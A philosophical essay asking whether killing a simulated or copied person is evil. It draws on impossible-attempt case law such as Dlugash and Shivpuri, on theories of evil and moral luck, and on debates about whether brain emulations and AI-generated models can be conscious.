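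Tillson's main argument concerns a character he calls the Devious Super Geek, a gifted programmer at your school who builds detailed models of you and your classmates and simulates doing terrible things to them. Tillson thinks the programmer has wronged you even if you never find out, because he disrespected you. Tillson then changes the case step by step. Two programmers swap programs, so that each attacks models of the other's classmates. Another models people he has never met, and yet another models imaginary members of real groups, such as immigrants or homeless people. Each of these still seems wrong to Tillson, and he concludes that simulating a wrong against any kind of being that matters morally disrespects the real beings of that kind. His conclusion extends to killing zombies, and even to killing enemy soldiers in a game about a just war, but he thinks the need to train real soldiers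 and police outweighs the wrong.

The most serious objection is that nobody else has a stake in what a stranger does alone with a game. Tillson's reply cites Thomas Nagel's remark that it is a misfortune for a man if his friends ridicule him behind his back, even if he never suffers from it. This is a good defence of the original case, in which the models depict you and your classmates, but a much weaker defence of the later ones, because the ridiculed man exists and an imaginary immigrant does not. Tillson has to say that the player disrespects all real immigrants at once, and his evidence is mainly that the case still seems wrong. Few people will have the same impression of his later case involving zombies.

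If Tom was an empty copy of a living man, that man might still have a complaint against Mara of the kind Tillson describes. She was not knowingly simulating anything, but Tillson holds that a person can be disrespectful without meaning to be, as when someone pushes into a queue.

Even if Tillson is right about Bert, he has shown only that Bert did something wrong. Under Hillel Steiner's theory, Bert's act would also be evil, since Steiner defines evil acts as wrong acts that give their doers pleasure. But combined with Tillson's conclusion, this definition would make everyone who enjoys a shooting game an evildoer. Critics already object that it would make a white lie evil if the liar enjoyed telling it.

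### The verdicts on Mara

Bert knows that Sam is a machine and only pretends to kill, while Mara believes that Tom is a man and is really trying to kill him. Her act is therefore a better candidate for evil than his. Someone might acquit Bert because pretending to kill is not trying to kill, but that reason does not apply to Mara. The table applies each definition to both of them, assuming that Tom had no mind.

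| Definition | Bert's act | Mara's act |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Not evil | Not evil |
| Kekes | Not evil | Not evil |
| Calder | Not evil | Not evil |
| Formosa (2008) | Not evil | Not evil |
| Kramer | Probably not evil | Evil if it counts as a failed attempt |
| Russell | Probably not evil | Evil if the intended harm counts as possible |
| Garrard | Unclear | Evil if her beliefs are what matter |
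| Morton | Unclear | Probably evil |
| De Wijze | Small-scale evil | Evil, at least on a small scale |

Some of these entries are debatable. An earlier definition of Card's includes harms that a wrongdoer "seriously risked". On the evidence she had, Mara seriously risked ending a life, but there was no life to end, so whether she meets this definition depends on whether risk is judged by the evidence or by the facts. Russell's list includes appreciating an extreme harm, which might cover Bert if "possible" harms include ones he only imagines.

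Garrard's theory is the hardest to apply. In it, an evildoer ignores a consideration that really is weighty enough to cancel her reasons for acting. If Tom had no mind, he had no life for Mara to take into account, and she ignored something she only believed was there. Garrard could still count the act as evil because of what Mara believed, which would suit a theory about how evildoers deliberate.

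The definitions that require actual harm face a problem here that Robot Torture does not show. They count neither Mara's act nor Bert's as evil, though he knew he was breaking a machine and she thought she was killing a man. Defenders of these definitions can still say that Mara is far more to blame than Bert, but they cannot express the difference by calling her act evil.

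## Trying to kill someone who turns out not to exist

Mara was sure that Tom was a man. If he had no mind, she was trying to commit a murder when there was no one to kill. Lawyers call this an impossible attempt. Courts have ruled on impossible attempts for more than a century, and their reasoning bears on Kramer's and Russell's definitions of evil, which cover some failed attempts.

### Empty beds and stuffed deer

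One night in March 1901, Newton Mitchell fired a revolver through the downstairs window of John Warren's house in Trimble, Missouri. He had once lodged there and knew where the bed stood, and he had asked Warren's wife why they couldn't marry "if the old man was out of the way". A bullet hit the pillow, but Warren had gone upstairs to sleep. The Supreme Court of Missouri upheld Mitchell's five-year sentence for attempted murder in *State v. Mitchell* (1902). It held that the shooting was still an attempt even though Warren was not in the bed, and compared it to reaching into an empty pocket to steal.

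Unlike Warren, Michael Geller may already have been dead when Melvin Dlugash shot him in a Brooklyn apartment in December 1973. By Dlugash's account, their friend Joe Bush shot Geller during a quarrel about rent, and a few minutes later Dlugash fired about five bullets into Geller's head and face. None of the three medical experts who testified could say with certainty whether Geller was still alive by then. The jury convicted Dlugash of murder, but the judges of the Court of Appeals of New York held in *People v Dlugash* (1977) that the verdict could not stand, because shooting a dead body is not murder. They also held that he could be guilty of attempted murder if he had believed that Geller was alive. The case went back to a lower court, the Appellate Division, whose judges reduced the conviction to attempted murder in a second decision, also called *People v Dlugash* (1977).

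Earlier American courts distinguished two kinds of impossibility. Factual impossibility, such as a pickpocket reaching into an empty pocket, was no defence. Legal impossibility was a defence, because what the person did would not have been a crime even when completed. A Missouri court therefore held that hunters who shot a stuffed deer, thinking it was alive, had not attempted to take a deer out of season. This distinction gives two answers about Mara. An empty Tom is much like the stuffed deer, since both are lifelike models and destroying a model is not murder. But he is also like Warren's bed, since in both cases the attacker wrongly believed a man was there.

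The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for the states, removed the defence of impossibility in almost all cases. Its section 5.01, which the textbook chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes, covers anyone who purposely does what would be the crime "if the attendant circumstances were as he believes them to be". If the crime involves causing a result, such as a death, acting with the purpose of causing it is also enough. New York adopted a similar rule in 1967, and the judges applied it to Dlugash. If Tom had been a living man, as Mara believed, she would have murdered him, so under this test she attempted murder.

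The House of Lords, then England's highest court, first rejected this approach but adopted it within about a year. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), the judges overturned the conviction of a woman who had bought a video recorder she believed was stolen, though there was no evidence that it was. They thought a guilty mind could not turn an innocent purchase into a crime. In *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), the court overruled that decision and upheld the conviction of a man who had agreed, for £1,000, to receive and distribute smuggled drugs. He believed the packages contained heroin or cannabis, but they contained snuff or some similar harmless substance.

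Lord Bridge, who had written one of the leading opinions in the first case, now said that it had been wrong. It had relied on a category of "objectively innocent" acts, but every failed attempt is innocent in that sense, since no completed offence results. He illustrated the point with a man who stabs his own bolster, a long pillow. The man has attempted murder if he mistakes the bolster for his enemy and means to kill him, but he has committed no crime if he knows what it is.

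The bolster case is close to Tom's, but the man's enemy presumably exists somewhere, as Warren did, while the man Mara meant to kill never existed. A closer precedent, which the Court of Appeals of New York also discussed, involved an illegal abortion. A New Jersey court upheld the conviction of a defendant who had agreed to perform the abortion on an undercover police investigator who was not pregnant.

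These decisions do not by themselves show that Mara's act was evil. Courts have to decide whom to punish, and the New York judges described the ultimate issue as whether a person's intentions and actions endanger society. Someone can be dangerous because of what they may do next. The reason that matters for Mara is the second one the judges reported for the New York rule, that impossibility does not reduce an offender's moral culpability.

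### The killings that Ross Ulbricht paid for

Ross Ulbricht founded Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, and may have ordered the death of someone who never existed. In March 2013 a user called FriendlyChemist threatened to publish the names and addresses of the site's customers. Ulbricht paid another user, redandwhite, $150,000 in bitcoin to kill FriendlyChemist, and received what looked like a photograph of the body. He then paid $500,000 for four more killings. Ten years later prosecutors charged a Canadian, James Ellingson, with drug trafficking and money laundering, and identified him as redandwhite. According to the IRS's *Silk Road drug vendor who claimed to commit murders-for-hire* (2023), the authorities had no evidence that any of the five murders took place.

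Some evidence suggests that the first target, FriendlyChemist, was invented. The Record's *Silk Road scammer charged with narcotics trafficking and money laundering* reported that prosecutors believe Ellingson told Ulbricht about the threat from one account and offered to kill the man from another. CTV News reported that, according to court documents, FBI investigators contacted Canadian police and found no record of the target's name in the country. Neither report proves that FriendlyChemist was invented, and the evidence about the name concerns only him.

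In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld Ulbricht's life sentence in *USA vs Ulbricht*. The New York prosecutors had not charged him with ordering the killings, but the trial judge found it more likely than not that he had commissioned at least five, and considered this when sentencing him. Ulbricht argued that murders which never happened could not support a life sentence. The appeals judges replied that he had wanted the murders, paid for them and believed they had been carried out, and that these facts mattered most in assessing his character and dangerousness, even if the supposed assassin had cheated him. President Trump pardoned Ulbricht in 2025.

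Federal investigators also alleged that Ulbricht had paid $80,000 for the murder of Curtis Green, a real Silk Road administrator. The supposed killer was an undercover agent who faked the death. Prosecutors later dropped the charge, and the courts did not rely on it when sentencing Ulbricht. If the allegation was true, Ulbricht ordered the murder of a real person and perhaps also of someone who did not exist, and he had no way of telling the difference. The appeals judges' reasoning would apply equally to both orders. But they were judging his character, so someone who thinks an evil person can act without doing evil could still agree with them.

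### Killing by witchcraft

Judging people on the facts as they believed them to be has awkward results when their beliefs are strange enough. Hasnas's *Once More unto the Breach* describes Jean-Claude, a voodoo practitioner who has fled Haiti for the United States. He passes a former member of the Haitian secret police in the street, goes home, makes a doll in the man's image and drives a needle through its heart. He firmly believes that this will kill his enemy. If the facts were as he believes, he would have committed murder, and he acted with the purpose of causing a death.

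Many people would hesitate to call this attempted murder. Legal scholars, and some judges in passing remarks, have therefore suggested a defence of "inherent impossibility". The textbook chapter *§ 27.07 Defense* notes that one US state has enacted it. The defence applies when a reasonable person would see the method as "completely inappropriate to the objectives sought".

That defence would not help Mara. Jean-Claude knows he is stabbing a model, and does it to kill a man somewhere else. Mara attacked what she believed was the man himself, using a method that would have killed any real man.

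Jean-Claude is still a problem for the moral argument. If his act isn't evil, then intending to kill someone and believing you are doing so are not enough to make an act evil. One could reply that he seems harmless because he is harmless, but that is only a reason not to imprison him and leaves open how wrong his act was. Mara also had to find the hardness to kill Tom while he was looking at her, and sticking a needle into a doll requires little of that. This difference matters a great deal on a theory like Morton's, which locates evil in the way a person gets past the ordinary inhibitions against violence.

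New Jersey would treat Jean-Claude differently, because its model jury instructions refer to the facts "as a reasonable person would have believed them to be". No reasonable person would have believed that the needle would kill anyone, so he would be innocent. Mara would still be guilty if anyone in her place would have taken Tom for a man. But if all her neighbours could see that he was an empty figure and only she was fooled, she would be innocent too. This may be a sensible limit on prosecutions, but it is hard to see why her neighbours' better judgement should make her act any less malicious.

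### Two killers and one victim

Suppose Nora kills a man called Neil, with the same motive, beliefs and weapon as Mara. Unlike Tom, Neil was a person, but neither woman could have known of any difference between the two victims. Did Nora do something worse than Mara?

The law often gives great weight to such a difference. If Warren had died in his usual bed, Mitchell could have been executed. Because Warren was upstairs, Mitchell could receive at most fifteen years. Thomas Nagel made this kind of luck a central problem in his essay *Moral Luck*. People generally accept that no one should be judged for what is outside their control, yet they judge a killer more harshly than someone whose bullet hit a passing bird instead. Nagel thought neither attitude was easy to give up.

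According to Crofts, Russell writes that failed attempts at extreme harm are "just as morally wrong, as many successful attempts". She objects that this undermines his claim that evil must be extremely harmful to at least one victim, and moves him towards judging people by their state of mind. She adds that Australian criminal law sets equal penalties for attempts and completed crimes. Her objection applies only partly to Russell's full definition, which also covers acts that are appropriately connected to a possible harm.

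Whether it covers Mara's act depends on what "possible" means. If a harm is possible only when it could have happened given all the facts, Mitchell's shot was not connected to a possible death either, because no bullet fired into that bed could have killed a man upstairs. Counting Mitchell's act as evil requires a looser sense, such as one in which the death was possible because Warren might have slept downstairs that night. That sense would exclude Mara's act, because an empty model could never have been a person. But her malice did not depend on this difference, since a person could have stood where Tom stood, as Neil shows, and she would have killed him.

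The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that murder is wrong because the killer intends the victim's death, so "the act is no less wrong if the victim does not die". On this view, a would-be murderer whose gun jams has acted as wrongly as one whose gun fires.

This argument doesn't quite cover Mara's case. Pruss sets aside the consequences of an act, but he says its circumstances can still be part of why it is wrong. His example is a murder victim's innocence, which he calls a circumstance and not part of the killer's intention. Tom's death would have been a consequence, but whether Tom was a person at all looks more like a circumstance. So one could accept what Pruss says about the jammed gun and still hold that murder is wrong partly because the victim is a real person.

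Equating Mara with Nora also requires the claim that circumstances an agent wrongly believes in can count as much as real ones. The example from The Philosophers' Magazine gives this some support, since the man who threw away a baby's candy for fun could not excuse himself by pointing out that it was poisoned.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends the opposite view, that wrongdoers who succeed deserve more punishment than those who fail. He argues that if luck cancels blame for results, it should also cancel blame for choices, and then nobody is to blame for anything. It was luck that Mitchell lodged with the Warrens and met Warren's wife, and without that he might never have fired at anyone. Moore's argument is a good reason not to rest the case for equality on luck alone, but it doesn't show that a death adds to the wrongness of the act.

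Remorse provides a more direct reason. If Mitchell had come to his senses the next morning, he would have been thankful that the bed was empty. His thankfulness would make sense because Warren's life had depended on the bed being empty. He could be thankful that Warren was alive and still think his own conduct just as bad as if Warren had died.

Michael Zimmerman accommodates both thoughts by holding that a killer and a would-be killer who fails through bad luck can be equally responsible, although the killer is responsible for more things. Nora is responsible for Neil's death as well as for her attempt, while Mara is responsible only for her attempt but is no less to blame. This seems to me too convenient only if one assumes that blame must increase with each further thing a person is responsible for, and nothing in the two cases requires that assumption.

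Trying and failing to kill a real person still differs from trying to kill somewho doesn't exist. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, no bullet fires, and she never does it again. Bowen argues that being put at risk is rarely or never a harm in itself, since on a standard account an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise be. If so, neither the housemate nor Warren was harmed, apart from any fear Warren felt later. But it is natural to think that the housemate had a very strong right not to be treated like that. Warren had such a right too and could complain that Mitchell had wronged him, whereas nobody has that complaint against Mara if Tom was empty.

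Treating the act as an attempt therefore preserves only part of the original verdict. People who called the killing evil at the time meant that Mara had done something terrible to Tom, which was false if he had no mind. They can still say that she did evil in trying to murder a man, if they accept that an act can be evil without wronging anyone in particular. Those who think evil always requires a wronged person, even an unharmed one, can call Mitchell's shot evil without saying the same of Mara's act.

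### What Mara believed

All of this depends on whether Mara believed Tom was a man. If she knew he was an empty figure, she was like the man who knows the bolster is a bolster. She may have enjoyed pretending to kill someone, as Bert did with his robot, but she did not try to kill anyone.

Suspicion is harder to classify. Under the Model Penal Code's definition, which OpenCasebook's *Appendix* reproduces, a person acts purposely with respect to a circumstance if she "believes or hopes" that it exists. Suppose Mara thought Tom was probably an empty figure, but hoped he was a man and would feel what she did. She was still trying to kill a man. Now suppose she hoped he was empty, thought he might not be, and destroyed him anyway because he was in her way. She was then gambling with a possible life, much like the woman playing roulette. But the housemate was really there and only the bullet was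 in doubt, whereas Mara's gamble put nobody at risk if Tom was empty. It was reckless, and she may deserve severe blame for it, but it was not attempted murder.

After the discovery, Mara would have good reason to claim that she had known all along. Dlugash similarly told the police that Geller had looked dead before he fired. The Court of Appeals of New York held that the jury did not have to believe him. He had fired repeatedly at the head from close range, helped Bush dispose of the guns, and at first falsely told the police that he learned of Geller's death only when he returned from a trip. If Mara hid Tom's body and lied about it, that would count against her too, but less heavily, because someone who had knowingly destroyed an empty figure might also hide it from neighbours who took it for a man. Her malice is better evidence, because it is hard to want someone to lose his life while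 believing that he has none. Bert could do so only by pretending.

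## When an approximate copy is a victim in its own right

If Tom had a mind, Mara succeeded in maliciously killing someone, which is enough for evil even under most definitions that require a seriously harmed victim. Much therefore depends on what investigators mean by calling Tom "only an approximate copy".

They may mean that Tom was a poor likeness, with the wrong temper or false memories of childhood, or that he lacked something a being must have before anyone can wrong it, such as the capacity to feel. These claims are separate, because a program that looks up stored answers could pass for the original on the telephone and feel nothing, while a botched copy could be terrified of dying.

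Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that in 2080 a company builds a brain emulation, a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain to some chosen level of detail. The emulation, Emma, starts with many of her settings at the average of thousands of volunteers' brains, so she resembles none of them. Her processing is at first so disordered that it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustment she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and after roughly another million she thinks coherently. Along the way the company deceives her, erases her memories and induces fear in her to get rid of unwanted thoughts. Bradley and Saad think this plausibly wrongs her, and her being unlike the volunteers would not excuse it. Her early disorder is a better excuse, because it is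 unclear whether she can be conscious at that stage.

Arbital's test is whether the model is itself a person, so erasing a conscious program is murder even if it poorly resembles the person it was modelled on. Accuracy matters only indirectly, because a very accurate model of a man may have to carry out something close to his thinking. A rough model of an aeroplane, for comparison, needs little more than its shape, weight and engine power, but a model accurate enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. Accuracy is therefore some evidence that a model is a person, though an inaccurate model may be one too.

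A principle from *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) supports this: one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if there is a relevant difference between them. The paper argues that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. Tom's false memories make him psychologically different from the original, but many people misremember their childhoods, and nobody thinks that makes it less wrong to murder them.

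### Hypotheses that are people

Someone can make a Tom without intending to create anyone. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky considers an AI built to predict the people around it. He compares its task to that of the astronomers who deduced Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which required them to track a simplified model of Uranus from moment to moment. The best model of a human being may likewise simulate a mind from moment to moment. If someone asked such a model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reasons he would. An AI might try and discard millions of such models before finding a good one, and these would be people "who die when they are disproven".

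One reply is that an efficient model would use abstractions. It might track a range of possible Toms at once without simulating any particular one. Yudkowsky answers that a part of the model labelled "abstract" still exists in the computation and interacts with the other parts, so the whole may be conscious. This shows only that abstraction does not rule out a conscious victim.

His proposed safeguard is a test called a nonperson predicate, which labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" even for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. The AI would run only the programs that the test had cleared.

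Such a test requires less knowledge than a full theory of consciousness. Its designers would need to know only one thing that every person must have, not what is sufficient for being a person. The test could then safely classify any program without it as not a person, presumably including Schelling's coloured squares.

Even so, a useful test would be hard to build. Arbital notes that a test which always returned "don't know" would be safe but worthless, because the AI still needs some models that predict people well. The test also can't classify every simulation of gravity as safe, since a large enough system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that encodes a person. A reader's comment adds that the test must not work by running the program, because that may already do the harm. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test.

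If investigators had a test like this and it ruled Tom out as a victim, that would establish premise 6 of the opposing argument, that Mara's act had no victim. If the result were "don't know", they would have learned nothing about whether the act had a victim.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) applies Bostrom's term "mind crime" to any abuse of beings that an AI creates within its own mind, whether or not it creates them to make predictions, and suggests that protective rules might have to cover an AI's private thoughts. Mara acted out of malice, but a mind crime need not involve any. A forecaster who deletes a million models, with no reason to suspect that they are people, is in the position of the man who fired into the bushes, and the result may be terrible without anyone having done evil.

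### Chalmers on simulated lives

In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that creates simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and tortures them to learn how people react to torture. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated humans were conscious and perhaps acceptable if they were not.

Chalmers uses a variant of the trolley dilemma to test whether consciousness is what matters. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver switches it to a track where it will kill five "zombies", near-duplicates of humans that have no experiences. Most of the people he has polled would kill the zombies. He concludes that consciousness is relevant to moral status, and his own view is that nothing has moral status without the capacity for consciousness. But his intuition wavers when the choice is between one conscious chicken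 and a planet of zombies. He somewhat qualifies the requirement in a later article, *Sentience and Moral Status*.

The blog post *Computer consciousness and ethics* imagines a machine that is aware of itself and has beliefs and desires but feels nothing. Putting it in a situation it dislikes seems bad, though not because of any experience. A commenter replies that nothing can dislike a situation unless it can feel. If the commenter is wrong, Tom might still have been a victim of some kind even if he had no experiences.

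Chalmers also denies that a victim must be able to suffer. He imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive and think but never feel pleasure or pain. He says that killing one to save an hour on the way to work would be monstrous. Peter Singer disagrees because he thinks a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. If Chalmers is right, learning that Tom's makers had left out his capacity for pain would not clear Mara.

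Chalmers believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same kind of consciousness as the original, so he refuses to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks anyone who finds this absurd to imagine that we are simulated and that our simulators want to kill five of us to save one of them. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that simulated people are conscious but thinks they count for less. It doesn't work against someone who doubts that they are conscious, because imagining being simulated and objecting already assumes that a simulated person can have a point of view.

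### Whether the right computation is enough

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Chalmers all assume that the right computation would be conscious on any hardware able to run it. Bostrom and Shulman call this the substrate-independence thesis, where a substrate is the material a system is made of. The best-known argument for it is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers says that consciousness probably would not fade or suddenly vanish during this process. He thinks the most plausible outcome is that it would survive, and that this makes it plausible that a simulated brain would be conscious too.

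In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this reasoning. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, can be conscious. He first argues that simulating something does not generally produce it. A computer that forecasts rain does not get wet, and one that simulates a stomach does not digest anything. Simulating Tom's brain would be certain to produce Tom's experiences only if computation were sufficient for experience, which is the claim in dispute. The reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated Mara already assumes that she would feel anything.

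Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the replacement argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If the material matters, the person's experience would change as the chips went in, and the person might not notice. Seth also doubts that chips could do the same job as neurons. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, spreads freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons apparently fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals that build up, which makes it hard to separate their signaling from their self-maintenance.

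Seth's positive case starts from the observation that living cells continually rebuild themselves and maintain a boundary with their surroundings, whereas a computer does not produce itself. In his account, the brain's predictions about the body help to keep the body alive, and emotions are how some of these predictions feel. Since even a single neuron is working to stay alive, he finds no level of the brain at which the living material stops mattering and a separable program begins. He doesn't claim to have disproved the rival view, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

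Other recent work develops parts of this case. Digital computers are designed in levels so that programmers working at one level can ignore those beneath it. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the brain has no such separation, because everything from the channels in a cell's membrane to the rhythms of the whole brain is so closely linked that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. But it adds that consciousness may need such organisation "whatever the substrate", which would leave room for a suitably built machine. Block, whose *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* appeared in 2026, argues that consciousness may depend on the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations as well as on the computations themselves, according to a summary in the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025).

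Scepticism about simulated minds can rest on grounds other than biology. Alexander Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that physical states count as symbols only when a conscious being sorts them into meaningful categories. If so, manipulating symbols could not create consciousness, because symbols would already depend on it.

The replies to Seth are also strong. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. Seth can agree, since he accepts that simulating a computation carries it out. The disagreement is over whether a mind is more like addition or a hurricane. Johannes Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

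Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept part of the worry about symbols. They require the states in a computation to be real divisions within the system that affect how it responds to disturbance, not labels an observer has attached. If consciousness depends on this kind of internal organisation, any system with the right organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. Their conclusion is conditional, so it does not refute Seth, but it means that anyone who says Tom was empty must identify what he lacked.

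Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two versions of biological naturalism. On the first, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material. They argue that no experiment could support this. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that did the same work, the patient would pass every test and insist on being conscious, and all tests of consciousness ultimately rely on such behaviour. On the second, living matter can process information in ways that machines cannot. This version is testable, but its defenders have to show both that a feature is unique to life and that consciousness depends on it. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals along their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine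 could not do the same.

A theory that nobody can test may still be true, as Klatzmann and Doerig concede. If the untestable version is true, investigators in Mara's case could learn that Tom ran on silicon, but no study of what he did or how he processed information could show that he felt nothing. They would have to infer that from a theory they could not check.

### From a sentence to an emulation

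The dispute matters more for some kinds of Tom than for others. At one extreme, Tom exists only in the sentence "Tom was afraid". A computer can store the sentence as a string of letters, but a reader's brain works out what they mean. Nothing computes Tom's fear, so computationalists, who think the right computation is enough for consciousness, agree with biological naturalists that there is nobody to harm.

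A novelist's Tom is more complicated, because her brain works out what he would say next and why, using some of her own memories and feelings. Her brain is also alive, so a biological naturalist cannot dismiss this Tom for being made of the wrong material. Both sides have to say that the novelist is the only conscious subject present.

One objection is that if a model of a person can be a person, anyone who imagines torturing Tom seems to really torture someone. A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* makes a similar point about the advice that authors should be cruel to their characters, wondering whether an author's mental simulation might be detailed enough to be a person.

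The answer depends on what the novelist's brain does. When she writes that Tom screamed, she decides that he screams and may wince as she does so. Nothing in her head keeps track of the damage to Tom's body, holds his attention on it or makes him struggle to escape. No suffering continues when she stops writing. She represents Tom as being in pain without producing the processes that would make up his pain, and any pain involved is her own. A sadist who only imagines atrocities likewise has no victim, so any evil in what he does must come from his motives.

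This reply relies on the limits of human imagination. A much more powerful mind might imagine Tom in enough detail to create someone who suffers, so for that mind, imagining torture could be torture. The objection makes this sound absurd only because no human can imagine a person in that much detail. Bostrom and Shulman allow a contented digital actor to play a character who is in pain, but not to use a kind of "method acting" that creates an inner character who suffers while the actor feels fine.

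A chatbot playing Tom works by computing which words are likely to come next, given the conversation so far and its training. Biological naturalists conclude that it isn't conscious. Computationalists can disagree about this, because their view doesn't specify which computations are sufficient for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig report broad agreement among scientists that current AI systems are not conscious, but much less agreement about why. Opinion about the future is more divided. According to *AI and Consciousness*, a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers found that 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

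Even a conscious chatbot might not contain a conscious Tom. The conscious subject could be the system that produces Tom's lines, just as an actor is the only person inside a costume. Even a perfect performance would not show whether Tom is conscious. Kanai and Ma note that a giant table of stored replies could match a person's outward behaviour completely, and that the two would be indistinguishable under their own earlier theory. They now think the theory must also consider the internal mechanism.

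The hardest case is a coarse brain model, which might compute the average activity of large groups of neurons while leaving out individual cells and most of their chemistry. Computationalists would ask whether it keeps the organisation that matters for consciousness. If that is the wide sharing of information across the brain, as one leading theory holds, a fairly coarse model might be enough. According to Arbital, a sapient being almost certainly does not require simulation down to the level of neurons. Klatzmann and Doerig draw a comparison with weather models, which capture a hurricane's size, speed and formation even though they cannot follow the atmosphere exactly.

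Biological naturalists would probably say that this model leaves out what matters, but some versions of their view allow for degrees. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a position called "biological analogy", on which a system is a stronger candidate for consciousness the more it resembles living organisms. On this view, differences from living things are reasons to doubt that a system is conscious, but they don't prove that it isn't.

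A full emulation computes the activity of every neuron and connection, and perhaps the chemistry and a simulated body as well. Computationalists conclude that this Tom was conscious and that Mara murdered him. Seth would still call him a simulation if he ran on an ordinary digital computer, because more detail would not make him alive. He would be more open to the possibility that a Tom built from more brain-like or lifelike materials was conscious. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, gives another reason for doubt. Findlay and colleagues (2024), cited by Kanai and Ma, argue that if this theory is correct, an ordinary computer could reproduce everything another system does without having the same experience.

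### If Tom was probably empty

Nobody can yet say which side is right, so people who learn that Tom was a full emulation have to work with probabilities. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025), a sceptic, puts the probability that roughly humanlike experience can occur in a simulation at 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that if such experience is possible, there is an even chance that Tom's makers achieved it. The probability that Tom was conscious is then 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%.

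A one-in-ten chance of killing a person was enough to make the act wrong relative to the evidence. Halving that chance would not excuse someone who knew the odds and erased another Tom for fun. Bostrom (2018) makes the same point in *The Interests of Digital Minds* with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One thinks he hears knocking inside but isn't certain, and the other takes this uncertainty as a reason to start pumping in the poison. Bostrom calls this reckless at the least.

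The calculation shows how to treat the next Tom, but it does not measure Mara's guilt. The investigators estimated the 5% after the discovery. Mara was sure she was killing a man, and odds she knew nothing about cannot lessen her guilt.

Nor does the calculation show that her act was 5% evil. If evil requires a harmed victim, there is a 5% chance that she did something fully evil and a 95% chance that she did not do evil at all. If a malicious attempt is enough, her act was evil either way. Someone who is unsure about both evil and consciousness can combine the two. Let *v* be the probability that evil requires a harmed victim, and *c* the probability that Tom was conscious. Assuming that these are independent, and that Mara's attempt counts as evil whenever no victim is required, the probability that her act was evil is

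*vc* + (1 − *v*).

If the probability that evil requires a victim (*v*) is 50% and the probability that Tom was conscious (*c*) is 5%, the probability that the charge against Mara is true is 52.5%. Raising *c* to 90%, as a confident computationalist might, brings it to 95%. If *c* stays at 5% but *v* rises to 80%, it falls to 24%. Someone certain that evil requires a victim should give the charge the same probability as *c*, however malicious Mara was.

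## Killings inside predictions and hypotheticals

Even if a full simulation of Tom's brain would have been conscious, someone might excuse his death in the prediction version as "only counterfactual", since it was part of the answer to what Mara would do. But "only counterfactual" can mean two things.

Running a simulation to make a prediction is an actual event, even if the situation it models never occurs. It is like a crash test, in which a car maker drives a car into a concrete block to learn what a head-on collision would do to it. The collision she is asking about has never happened on any road and perhaps never will, but the test still wrecks the car and would kill anyone asleep on the back seat. Considering a hypothetical without simulating it is like only thinking about a collision, which wrecks nothing.

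### Four ways to predict a murder

A forecaster called Iris wants to know whether Mara, a living woman in this variant, would kill Tom if they met. Whether anyone dies depends on how Iris finds out. The table applies if full simulations of people are conscious.

| Method | What happens in the computer | Does anyone die? |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | Each state of Mara and Tom produces the next | Yes, Tom does |
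| Replay | Stored states from an earlier run pass through memory | Not again, but Tom died in the earlier run |
| Shortcut | A rough rule, or a run of Mara with an empty figure as Tom | No, though a simulated Mara may attempt murder |
| No computation | Nothing | No |

How little Iris keeps from a full run makes no difference, because Tom has to live through the scene before she gets an answer, even if she needs only a yes or a no. The forum post *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent* imagines someone who decides what to do by simulating an hour of another person's life after each possible action, including torture that he is very unlikely to choose. From each run, he keeps only a score for how things turned out.

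The post then proposes a way to disguise the computation. The decision-maker adds the numbers that describe the person to numbers that describe some rocks, runs the sum forward by an hour, and subtracts the rocks' numbers at the end. If the simulated physics is linear, so that the sum evolves as its two parts would separately, he gets the right answer without ever running a recognisable description of a person. Commenters replied that he could subtract the rocks' numbers at any moment during the run and find the person in the same state as in the undisguised simulation. The writer withdrew the argument and now thinks that information about torture can be diluted but not removed, and that its moral weight falls as it is diluted. The first claim seems right, but the second is doubtful in this example because adding the rocks takes nothing away from the person.

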